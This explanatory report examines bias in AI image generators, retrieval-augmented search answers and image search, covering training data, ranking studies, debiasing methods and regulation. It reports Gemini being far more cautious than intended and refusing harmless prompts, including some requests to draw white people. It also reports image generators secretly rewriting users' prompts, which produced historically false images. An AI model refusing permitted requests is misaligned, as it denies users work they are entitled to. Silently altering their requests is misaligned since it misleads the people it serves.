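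Training on generated pictures does not always amplify bias. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Tianwei Chen and colleagues gradually replaced the real pictures in two datasets with pictures from Stable Diffusion and trained new models on the mixture. Bias did not consistently grow, and on some tasks it shrank. Current generators also differ in their biases. In Balestri's test, GPT Image 1.5 mostly drew men and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image mostly drew women, so a dataset that included pictures from both might be fairly even on sex. But the software labelled the great majority of people in both generators' pictures as white, so training on these pictures is more likely to reduce the variety of races.

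### Datasets that outsiders cannot see

This tracing depends on counting captions, so the same few open models recur across studies. OpenAI has not released the 400 million pairs behind the original CLIP. In 2023, Birhane and colleagues complained that Google's papers on its image generators Imagen and Parti withheld critical details of the training data. With a closed model, an auditor can measure G, the share of women in the output, but has no T to compare it with. Findings from LAION may apply to a closed model if the company uses similar web pictures, but companies also license pictures, write new captions by machine and apply their own filters.

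Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary of sources doesn't show how often the word "engineer" appears in captions for pictures of women, or whether those captions mention the person's sex. A company could count these captions itself and publish the totals without releasing any pictures.

Open datasets are also becoming harder to check, because LAION distributes links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy from September 2022 that still had 91% of LAION-400M. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues could retrieve only 46% of the pictures from their million LAION-5B links.

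## Controlled tests of retrieval and summarisation

An AI search answer depends on both the pages the system fetches and what the model learned in training. Outsiders can't change what Google retrieves, so researchers build their own small retrieval systems, keep the model fixed and vary the documents it receives.

### How a retriever scores a page

Older retrievers match words. The standard method, BM25, scores a page higher the more often it contains the words of the query, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and corrects for the page's length. Newer "dense" retrievers compare embeddings. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, used a typical one, which scores a document d against a query q by their dot product,

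s(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ,

and passes the five highest-scoring documents to the model. If every embedding has length 1, this score is the same as the cosine.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers: how much a text concerns a country's IQ, how much it gives figures, and how much it discusses research methods. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without such clear meanings. The query "Sierra Leone IQ" might be (0.8, 0.6, 0). A list page that gives a figure, at (0.6, 0.8, 0), would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A critique of the national IQ dataset, at (0.6, 0, 0.8), would score 0.48.

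This formula doesn't measure whether a page is right. If the web has five list pages about Sierra Leone, they fill all five places and the model never receives the critique. A critique headed "Is Sierra Leone's average IQ really 45?" would score much better, but most critics write about the dataset as a whole. Commercial search engines combine such scores with many other signals, so a page that disputes the question can still rank first, for example if many sites link to it.

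### Gender in ranked passages

Dense retrievers and other neural rankers learn from text, so they might pick up its stereotypes. In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) compared BM25 with six neural rankers on 8.8 million web passages. They used 1,765 real Bing queries that annotators had judged to contain no reference to gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect". One version of their measure was the share of top results containing any of 32 male words, such as "he", minus the share containing any of 32 female words.

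The gap in the top ten results was 3.9 percentage points for BM25, 5.2 for a large ranker based on the language model BERT, and 5.6 for a smaller one. The neural rankers favoured male words more than BM25 did in 92 of 96 comparisons across different measures and numbers of results, though many of these comparisons overlap.

The paper calls all the rankers strongly biased towards men, but its results don't establish this, because the passages may contain more male words than female ones and the measure doesn't correct for that. The difference between BM25 and the neural rankers is better evidence, because they all worked from the same passages. But the researchers chose their queries from those with the most lopsided results, so the size of the difference may not hold for ordinary searches.

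A follow-up, *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (2021), added a baseline that depends only on the collection and found that every ranker it tested was less balanced than this baseline. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) reused the 1,765 queries to test a ranker with adjustable gender bias. Stronger control made its rankings slightly less accurate. Google began using BERT in its search engine in 2019, but its version of BERT and the rest of its search system differ from those tested here.

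### When the retrieved pages disagree

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested how models answer when their sources disagree. They collected real web paragraphs that gave opposite answers to contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave each model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and counted how often its answer agreed with each paragraph. The models included Llama 2, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude.

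The researchers then edited the "yes" paragraphs. Compared with a harmless addition ("Thanks for reading!"), adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or made a paragraph less successful. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question made a paragraph substantially more successful. In every model except GPT-4, paragraphs whose embeddings were closer to the question were also more successful. A list page that closely matches the query could therefore have an advantage both when the system retrieves it and when the model writes the answer.

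In the study, these models gave little weight to signs of credibility within the text. The researchers left out web addresses and told the models to use only the text supplied, so the results don't show how the models treat a source's reputation.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, directly tested how a source's reputation affects 13 newer open-weight models, which anyone can download. They invented people, places and organisations so that the answers couldn't be in the models' training data, then supplied two tables that disagreed on one fact. Naming a source for each table shifted the models' answers. Governments had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

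Repetition overturned this order. When the same table from one social media user appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when two different users posted identical tables, but only 6 points when both users were listed above a single copy. The repeated text therefore mattered far more than the number of people who agreed. Most of the models rarely chose "Can't be answered", although they had too little information to settle the conflict.

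Websites that publish lists copy one another, so a single doubtful table of national IQs could reach a model as five pages with the same figures. The experiment used tables and multiple-choice answers, with no step-by-step reasoning, so a model that writes freely might handle repetition better.

Models can also judge a site's authority from its name. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) had five open-weight models score lists of websites for authority and compared the rankings with PageRank, a measure based on links from other important sites. The best model, Qwen3 32B, had a rank correlation with PageRank of 0.74 when it saw only the names and 0.63 when it also saw text from the pages. In a separate test with 120 yes/no questions, selecting pages by authority made the answers more accurate.

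However, PageRank measures prominence, not accuracy. Selecting sources by authority would probably remove "lowest IQ" lists, but it could keep Lynn's papers because they appeared in journals from a major publisher.

These newer models do respond to source names, but Wan and colleagues never showed names to the older models, so it is unclear whether this is an improvement. Neither 2026 study included a closed model such as those behind AI Overviews and Copilot.

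### Supplying stereotyped documents

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on social bias. The researchers tested 16 models on the Bias Benchmark for QA, the source of the ambiguous questions that Google's AI search usually answered with stereotypes. Each model answered first without documents, then with ten documents retrieved from a stereotyped collection, a counter-stereotyped collection or a mixture of the two. Each document was a single sentence, such as "women don't know how to drive" in the stereotyped collection and the same sentence about men in the counter-stereotyped one.

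The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones, so zero means both were equally common. These are the results for five of the models on ambiguous questions about gender.

| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Mixed | Counter-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
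| Mistral 7B Instruct | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias score in all 16 models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. A model that shows almost no bias by itself, like the large Qwen model, can become biased when given biased pages. The documents had much less effect when the question contained enough information for a correct answer.

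The paper also says that counter-stereotyped documents lowered the score in every model, but its table shows small increases in three, including o4-mini. The mixed collection raised the score in eight models and lowered it in eight. The experiment therefore shows that answers tend to follow the slant of the documents, not that retrieval itself adds bias. The documents were sentences written to express a stereotype or its reverse, whereas web pages are longer and less blunt.

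### Documents that look fair

Hu and colleagues tested whether carefully filtering the documents would be enough to prevent bias. They gave two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini collections in which between 0% and 100% of the documents were unfair. The models gave biased answers when only 20% of the documents were unfair, and larger shares generally made the bias worse. Even with no unfair documents, many results were less fair than without retrieval. With retrieval, the models gave more definite answers and fewer replies such as "I do not know", which left more room for stereotypes.

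The design may partly explain this result. In the question-answering test, the "fair" documents were solved questions in which the text identified the right person. Five such examples could lead a model to name somebody even when the next question contains no evidence. In another test, the models predicted American students' reading results in PISA from similar students' records. One of the fairness measures compares how often the models predict a high score for each sex. Girls scored higher on average in that round, so this measure would penalise accurate predictions.

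In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss of caution with different documents. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two Wikipedia articles, one about a woman and one about a man, was relevant to a topic. When both were relevant, ordinary retrieval hardly changed the model's preference for men, which went from 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points. When neither was relevant, the model correctly answered "Neither" 52% of the time without retrieval and only 22% with it. Among its wrong choices, the share that were articles about women rose from 53% to 58%.

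The order of documents had a larger effect. The researchers supplied the correct articles by hand and changed only which came first. Answers favoured men by 13.3 points when the man's article came first and by 0.9 points when the woman's did. A system that always ranks men slightly higher could therefore produce a noticeable skew even if it retrieves both sexes equally often. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes such position effects in its model of how bias spreads, and notes that few studies have looked at several documents together.

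Ordinary text can also reduce bias. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B with passages retrieved from Wikipedia or from C4, the filtered web text described in the previous section. Its main score measures how far the model favours stereotyped words over alternatives. The score fell from 2.72 without retrieval to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with C4. For race, it fell from 2.74 to about 2.5, and for gender from 2.11 to 1.66. Only the score for social class rose.

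The result reversed when the researchers told the model to reason step by step. The score was 2.77 without retrieval, 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with C4. The increase came from combining reasoning with retrieval, since reasoning alone barely changed the overall score (2.72 to 2.77), although the paper attributes it to the reasoning. This matters because many current products reason before they answer, but the researchers ran each condition only once, and an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is a poor guide to how today's models reason.

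*The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) reports that retrieval often made small models less fair, including Llama 3 8B, which the other study also tested. Because both studies used the same model, its size can't explain why their results differ. Differences in the documents and bias tests are more likely causes.

### When balanced documents are not enough

A retriever can return accurate pages and still favour one group. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, used questions that a woman's or a man's name could answer equally well, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" They retrieved one Wikipedia passage per question and tested six models. The bias score was the share of answers about women minus the share about men, so a score of −1 would mean every answer was about a man.

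Without documents, the six models scored between −0.51 and −0.67. The retrieved passages scored −0.25, so they favoured men less than the models did. Yet retrieval hardly improved the models' answers, which scored between −0.51 and −0.66.

The researchers then trained versions of the retriever's embedding model that favoured women to different degrees. They described the results with a straight line,

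R = sE + L + ε,

where R is the bias of the final answers, E that of the retrieved passages, L that of the model without documents, s the model's sensitivity to what it reads, and ε everything else, such as irrelevant passages.

For the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, R was −0.64 with the original passages (E = −0.25) and reached zero when the passages favoured women by 0.32. A line through these two points has a slope of about 1.1, so the passages strongly affected the answers. But the line also gives R ≈ −0.36 at E = 0, so with balanced passages the model's own bias would still make its answers favour men by about 36 percentage points.

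The retriever's slant affected several models much less on political questions, so a correction for one kind of bias may not work for another. All of these tests used a single passage, whereas a commercial search answer usually draws on several.

### Can users check the links?

Google and Microsoft defended their national IQ answers partly by pointing out readers could follow the links. Links protect readers only if they support the answer, readers open them, and the linked pages are reliable.

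Early AI search products often made statements that their citations did not fully support. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford had people check answers from four of these products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Xu and colleagues' 2026 results for AI Overviews imply that the cited pages supported about 89% of claims. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the first study counted sentences and citations while the second counted claims, but wrong citations are probably no longer the main problem.

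*Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge* (Li and Sinnamon, 2024) tested ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity over seven days with 48 real queries on four public issues. The sentiment of the answers varied with the query and the topic, and the sources were mostly news, business and digital media sites. The audit wasn't mainly about race or sex, and the products have changed since. But the sentiment result is consistent with the worry that a hostile question about an ethnic group will get a hostile answer, with links that appear to support it.

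In the Pew analysis of browsing data from March 2025, users clicked a source link inside the AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Readers might check sources more often when an answer surprises them, but an answer that repeats a stereotype is unlikely to surprise someone who already believes it.

Links can also increase trust even if nobody opens them. In a randomised experiment with a large US sample, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found that citations made people trust AI search answers more, even when the citations were wrong or invented. Even an accurate citation can make a false claim look better established if the source is a "lowest IQ" list.

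### Running the same query with and without search

Retrieval is most likely to add bias when the question doesn't contain enough information to answer it and the retrieved pages share a slant. It can reduce bias when the pages are about ordinary subjects or contradict the stereotype, and the model relies on them. To check a particular query, a researcher can run it on the same model many times with search on and many times with search off, and save the pages the model retrieves.

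Suppose that, without search, a model adds a safety warning to 10 of 100 answers about being alone with an Algerian and 8 of 100 about being alone with an Italian. With search, the counts are 40 and 10. Turning on search has widened the gap by 28 percentage points, from 2 to 30. If the gap had been 30 points with and without search, the model's own associations or the company's safety rules would explain it better than the retrieved pages.

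Turning on search also changes the instructions and makes the prompt longer, so this comparison doesn't prove that the content of the pages caused the increase. Experiments by Hu and Wu suggest that the presence of documents may be enough to make a model less cautious. A better test would include a third condition with neutral pages of similar length. A fourth could give the model the pages retrieved for "Italian", with the nationality changed to "Algerian". If the warnings disappear in that condition, the pages originally retrieved for "Algerian" were responsible.

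The case reports allow only a rough version of this test, because the Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews use different versions of Gemini. Google and OpenAI let developers turn web search on or off for the same model, so outsiders can run the first two conditions properly and build the others by pasting in pages. Only Google can turn off retrieval in AI Overviews and keep everything else the same.

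## Remedies and how well they have worked

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the training data, the finished model or the ranking of results, or by adding rules to the product. Companies have mostly relied on rules for their live products, and have published little about how well those rules work. Most published tests of remedies use open models, because outsiders can retrain them or change how they run.

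### Balancing the training data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran the largest test of balanced data, training more than 150 CLIP-type models for *CLIP the Bias*. They tried to correct both a shortage of women or men in the data as a whole and a link between sex and occupation.

Suppose 100 pictures in a collection show pilots, and 80 of those pilots are men. The researchers' algorithm gives every picture a weight q between 0 and 1, which is its chance of staying in the training set. For an even split between the sexes, the weights should satisfy

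E[q(s − ½)y] = 0,

where E is the average over all pictures, s is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and y is 1 if the picture shows a pilot. A weight of 0.25 for the male pilots and 1 for the female ones leaves 20 of each. In the study, balancing removed about 10% of the examples.

Models trained on ordinary data lean towards "man" or "woman" even for pictures that give no evidence of either. Training on balanced data worked well to reduce this bias. The data used last had a large effect, even if they made up only a tenth of a model's training. A company could therefore reduce the bias fairly cheaply by using balanced data at the end of training, but further training on ordinary data might undo the improvement.

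The link between sex and occupation was harder to reduce, and weakened only in proportion to how long the model trained on balanced data. In one test, a model saw a picture of a man and one of a woman and had to choose which showed, say, a nurse. For the most lopsided occupation, the gap between how often it chose each sex fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. On the first set, the model chose one sex about 69% of the time before balancing and 65% after.

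Some of the remaining bias may come from indirect associations. A model can link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and other pictures show men with machines. The researchers also tried balancing such related objects. This made the models more neutral overall but weakened the correction for occupations, probably because the algorithm could not meet all the conditions at once.

Balancing also made the models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, the skill image search needs, because it removed many pictures of people. With a newer design and a filter for poorly matched captions, the loss disappeared, and the correct caption came up in the top five for 87.1% of test pictures instead of 86.0%. However, Hong and colleagues found that such filters can reduce the share of women in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing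 helps but is not enough alone.

### Changing or steering the generator

Developers can also correct bias while the model generates an image, without changing the training data. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each picture, the method picks one of two directions at random, with equal odds. It then pushes the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, at each step of removing noise. The user's prompt and most of the composition stay the same.

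The test covered 150 occupations, 86 of which leaned male and 64 female. With steering, the median share of women in each group came within 4 percentage points of 50%. Some individual jobs still had large errors, which the median hides. Steering hardly worked for "dishwasher", since the word also means a machine. The method also relies on a table of terms already identified as biased, so it does nothing for a job that isn't listed.

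The effects of fine-tuning can carry over to occupations not used in training. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) had the same version of Stable Diffusion draw batches of people and used a classifier to guess their sex and race. They worked out the smallest set of changes that would bring each batch to the target mix, then adjusted the model in that direction. They trained it on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others.

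The average gap between men and women fell from 67 percentage points to 23, or from about an 84–16 split to 62–38. Part of the remaining gap is noise, because with 60 pictures per job even a perfectly balanced model would show an average gap of about 10 points (√(2/60π) ≈ 0.10). When the researchers corrected sex and race together, the gender gap fell to 16 points. The average gap between pairs of racial groups fell from 42 points to 9, where the maximum for four groups is 50.

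The results also show that such a correction can be narrow. A model corrected only for race still had a gender gap of 74 points. The joint correction reduced the racial gap only from 39 points to 30 on prompts taken from real captions, such as a request for an oil painting of a philosopher. One of the older methods tested for comparison raised the gender gap from 67 points to 98.

The classifier also could not reliably tell white, Middle Eastern and Latino faces apart, so the researchers combined them into one group, and a "balanced" set of pictures gave all three together a quarter of the total. When the researchers adjusted the part of the model that generates the image, instead of the part that processes the prompt, the model sometimes learned to produce faces that the classifier labelled as one sex and people would have labelled as the other, which an audit using similar software might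 count as progress.

Newer methods work on more capable models. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) edits the numbers that represent the prompt and needs no retraining. In tests on the generator FLUX, with 100 pictures per profession, it made the pictures of carpenters and judges more varied in sex and race while keeping the professions recognisable. *FairFlow* (2026) had the best average fairness score of the methods it compared on both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, but not the best gender score on Stable Diffusion 3. A rival method preserved picture quality but barely changed who appeared.

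*BiasIG* (2026) compared eight models and three debiasing methods and found that the methods achieved little. It also found that recent models were fairly balanced on sex but not on race. Balestri's audit supports the finding on race, but neither product it tested was balanced on sex.

Most of these tests use single photographs, which may make the remedies look more effective than they are. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) found biased content in 25.9% of photographs generated by commercial models. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics, where several people appear and the model has to assign their roles.

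Developers must choose the target distribution for each of these methods. *FairGen* (2025) can match any distribution a developer sets, but it does not determine which one is fair. *Fair Diffusion* can produce a 70–30 split as easily as an even one, and someone could use it to strengthen a stereotype.

### Re-ranking search results

An image search engine can reorder its results without changing the model or the pictures. Suppose its operators want at least 40% of the results to show women, wherever a user stops scrolling. The top k results must then include at least 0.4k pictures of women, rounded down, which means 1 in the top 3, 2 in the top 5, 3 in the top 8 and 4 in the top 10.

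The engine fills the positions in order. If the next position would leave too few women, it takes the highest-ranked remaining picture of a woman. Otherwise it takes the highest-ranked remaining picture of anyone. Here is the result for a list whose first four women originally ranked 5th, 9th, 11th and 13th.

| New position | Women required so far | Picture placed there, by original rank |
|---|---|---|
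| 1 | 0 | 1 (man) |
| 2 | 0 | 2 (man) |
| 3 | 1 | 5 (woman) |
| 4 | 1 | 3 (man) |
| 5 | 2 | 9 (woman) |
| 6 | 2 | 4 (man) |
| 7 | 2 | 6 (man) |
| 8 | 3 | 11 (woman) |
| 9 | 3 | 7 (man) |
| 10 | 4 | 13 (woman) |

The top ten now has four women instead of two, because the pictures originally ranked 11th and 13th replace those ranked 8th and 10th. If relevance falls slowly down the list, few users would notice the change. The results lose more relevance when the first suitable picture of a woman is ranked 90th, and the method fails if the engine found no pictures of women.

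Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, tested several methods of reordering Google's image results for ten occupations. Their bias score compares the share of women at every depth of the list with the share in US labour statistics, and zero means a perfect match. The most effective method always takes the next picture from the sex furthest below its target. It cut the score for "CEO United States" from 0.172 to 0.021. For primary school teachers, the score fell only from 0.135 to 0.100, perhaps because the results contained too few men to move up.

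Random swaps were much less useful. They lowered the "CEO United States" score to 0.144 at best and slightly raised the scores of occupations that had little bias to begin with. Another established method halved the CEO score but made the results for police officers worse. Feng and Shah measured only bias, so their figures don't show whether users would have found the reordered results less relevant.

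In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), Sahin Cem Geyik and colleagues described a similar method that LinkedIn had introduced in its search tool for recruiters. In an experiment on the site, the method nearly tripled the number of searches whose results had a representative mix of women and men, without a significant change in the company's business measures. LinkedIn's own staff reported these results, and they did not show that more women were hired.

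### Why patching one query leaves its variants

Feng and Shah chose the query "CEO United States" because Google seemed to have fixed its results for "CEO" alone. According to the University of Washington, where both worked, the share of women in results for an occupation such as CEO matched current statistics, but adding "United States" brought up fewer women. Google's results for "CEO UK" showed only men. Bing had the same weakness. On Google, even "CEO" and "chief executive officer" gave clearly different results.

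Shah suspected that the companies had fixed the bias only "on the surface". That is plausible, but comparing the results for "CEO" and "CEO United States" doesn't prove it. "CEO" tends to bring up stock photos, while "CEO United States" may bring up news pictures of the people who run the largest American companies, nearly all of whom were men. A search engine could show the same difference even if its company had never tried to fix the bias.

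A patch tied to particular words can cover only a small share of possible searches. Combining the 685 occupations that Guilbeault and colleagues studied with 195 countries gives 133,575 queries, and adjectives and other languages would add more. People can also find the gaps without bad intentions. Bing had already restricted its suggestions for "Jews are" when a journalist found other suggestions that were just as bad, and Google's August 2026 fix for nationalities apparently left the warning in place for people from Virginia Beach.

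Testing an image generator only on simple prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" can miss other prompts that produce more skewed pictures. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) used a language model to look for natural-sounding prompts that produce the most skewed pictures. Small changes of wording raised the share of men to as much as 95% in Stable Diffusion XL.

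A rule that responds to the meaning of a query catches more variants, but it will also affect harmless queries. Engineers can measure how many variants a fix misses and how many harmless queries it affects by testing it on queries they did not see while building it. None of the companies has published such a test for the corrections it announced.

### Blocking answers and preferring better sources

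Google gave its fullest account of such rules on 30 May 2024, after AI Overviews had told people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. The advice about rocks came from a data void, a subject on which little has been published. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained that hardly anyone had ever asked how many rocks to eat, and that one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article republished by a geology software company.

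Reid said Google had improved its detection of nonsensical queries, cut back on satire, and limited the use of forum posts and similar material where they could give misleading advice. It had also stopped showing AI Overviews for some kinds of query where they weren't helping, and tightened its rules for health queries. Reid said Google tries to make changes that improve results for whole groups of queries instead of correcting them one at a time.

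Five months later, Hermansson got an IQ of 45.07 for Sierra Leone. None of the listed changes would clearly have prevented that, because the query makes sense and the list sites are neither satire nor forums. The rules were aimed at the errors that had just embarrassed the company, and this race science result was a different kind of error.

Reid also reported that AI Overviews broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That rate includes only the violations that Google found under its own policies. An answer that treats an Algerian as more dangerous than an Italian may not violate any policy when read by itself. Counting unique queries also gives a question that one person asked the same weight as one that a million people asked.

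Blocking an answer reliably removes the AI's wording, but the source pages remain, so the national IQ figures could reappear in a featured snippet. Blocking also removes correct answers, and a company can reverse it without notice, as Google may have done with answers about Covid.

Favoring authoritative sources is meant to improve an answer rather than remove it, but for national IQ the system could still use Lynn's papers because they appeared in journals. It would be better to tell users that no reliable figure exists, though no published test shows how often AI Overviews now say this.

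### Rewriting the user's prompt

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to its image generator DALL-E 2. When a prompt described a person without giving a race or sex, such as "firefighter", the pictures would better reflect the diversity of the world's population. The system apparently did this by adding words such as "black" or "female" to the end of the prompt. Users soon inferred this when they entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got pictures of signs with those words.

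OpenAI reported that, after the change, people were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It didn't publish the starting rate, so the improvement could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The test measured only whether people noticed diversity, not whether the pictures still suited the request.

In February 2024, about three weeks after Google's Gemini app began making pictures of people, users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Others got popes, Vikings and American Founding Fathers of the wrong race or sex. For some users, Gemini refused to draw white people but agreed to the same request for another group. Google switched off pictures of people on 22 February and began to restore them in late August, starting with paying users.

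Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president then in charge of search, gave two reasons the day after the shutdown. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan added that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that image.

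A simple calculation shows how the first error can arise. If a rule picks one of four racial groups at random for each person, and the app returns four pictures, at least one picture will show someone who isn't white in 99.6% of cases (1 − 0.25⁴). That may be what the company wants when a user requests "a doctor", but when the request is for a German soldier in 1943, it produces a false picture nearly every time. The rule needs to check first whether the request already implies who should appear.

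Rewriting prompts can also add stereotypes. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) tested the hidden rewriting in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 with 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The systems added far more cultural detail to prompts about non-Western or non-English-speaking settings than to prompts about the United States, and they drew it from a narrow set of clichés whatever the topic. When the researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts to generators that do no rewriting, the rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures, which is good evidence that the rewriting was a cause.

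The instructions that guide prompt rewriting may be easier to improve than the model itself. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), a language model predicts what bias the standing instructions would cause for a given prompt, then writes new instructions that promote fairness. This tailors the instructions to each prompt, unlike adding words from a fixed list. But a model told to promote diversity could depict history inaccurately, as Gemini did, unless it is also required to respect historical fact.

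### Who decides the default

Critics of these rules argue that a company should not secretly change a user's request to suit its own politics. They say that when someone asks for "a Viking", the company replaces that request with its own view of how society should look. The refusals to draw white people strengthened this complaint because they treated white people differently from everyone else. Critics also object that a few employees can set the default for billions of pictures.

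Defenders of correcting these models reply that leaving a model uncorrected is also a decision about what it shows. The prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify a sex, so an uncorrected model's default depends on its training pictures, which come from stock agencies and website owners. That default can give users a less accurate picture of the profession. In Bloomberg's 2023 test, women made up a far smaller share of the doctors generated by Stable Diffusion than of doctors in the American workforce.

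The defenders are right that no default is neutral, but this doesn't justify every correction. In 2024 DALL-E 3 drew mostly female pilots, which matched neither an equal split between men and women nor labour statistics, and both sides can agree that the pictures of Nazi soldiers were wrong. The critics' best objection is to the secrecy. Companies could address it and still keep the corrections by showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them switch the rewriting off.

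The US government has acted on the critics' complaints. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which mentions the Founding Fathers, the pope and the Vikings but does not name Gemini. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to build in partisan judgements on purpose unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

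The order is narrower than its title suggests. It applies only to language models that agencies buy, and it defines a language model as one that answers in natural language, which seems to exclude pure image generators. In December 2025, guidance from the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to ask sellers for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. The order lets sellers meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing their instructions to the model.

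Someone could also use the first principle against race science, because giving Sierra Leone's IQ to two decimal places leaves out the uncertainty in the figure. The second principle is harder to apply. It counts deliberate corrections as ideology but does not cover a skew that the developer found in the data and left there. A cautious company might therefore drop its corrections and keep the skew.

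### The Munich ruling

European courts have instead considered who is responsible for false AI answers. The regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on 28 May in a case brought by two related publishing companies. When a user typed the name of one company's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes", listed the supposed tricks and advised readers what to do. It had confused the publishers with other firms, and none of the linked pages connected them.

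German courts normally hold a search engine liable only after someone has told it about an obvious violation, because it can't check every page it links to. The Munich judges decided that this protection did not cover the Overview. Google's system had evaluated the pages and written new statements, so these were Google's own content. Google could also at least compare them with the sources. For the same reason, the company could not use the exemption from liability that the Digital Services Act gives to services that store other people's material. The court did not decide whether a duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google had not checked.

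Google argued that users could follow the links, much as it had in the national IQ case. The judges answered that a reader's chance to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it. They also noted that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every answer. The disputed text had disappeared from Google by then, but the court still issued an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

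The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) also cites an analysis in which 56% of correct AI Overviews contained something the linked sources didn't support. This can be consistent with the finding by Xu and colleagues that cited pages supported about 89% of individual claims, because each answer can contain several claims. If an answer makes seven claims, each with an 89% chance of support, all seven will be supported only 44% of the time (0.89⁷). Statements that go beyond the sources, which were important in the Munich ruling, may therefore be common.

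The ruling is a temporary injunction by a lower court, and So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal. The publishers could sue because the Overviews identified them. An Algerian who reads that Algerians are dangerous would probably find it much harder to sue, since the answer doesn't mention any particular person. The court's view of opinions could matter more in such cases. According to The Decoder, the court gave an AI's opinion less protection as free speech because an algorithm produced it and nobody holds it as a belief.

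### How far other laws reach

The Digital Services Act addresses harm to groups. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, whether their services create systemic risks, including to the right to non-discrimination. They must then take reasonable steps against those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. But the law sets no limit on how skewed a page of results may be, and a company can meet its duties while producing some racist answers.

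The EU's AI Act is stricter about data, but only for systems on its high-risk list. For example, developers of software that ranks job applicants must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. General search engines and image generators aren't on that list. The Act didn't help the Munich publishers either, because LG München I found that the only right it gives people is to complain to a regulator, in addition to any rights they have under other laws.

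Discrimination law mostly protects people who are refused something or treated worse in areas such as work, housing and credit. It can apply to a recruiter's search tool that ranks women lower, but it is poorly suited to demeaning answers, because everyone who types the query may get the same text and the person insulted may not be the user. The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services also excludes the content of media and advertising. Whether an AI answer counts as media content is an open question.

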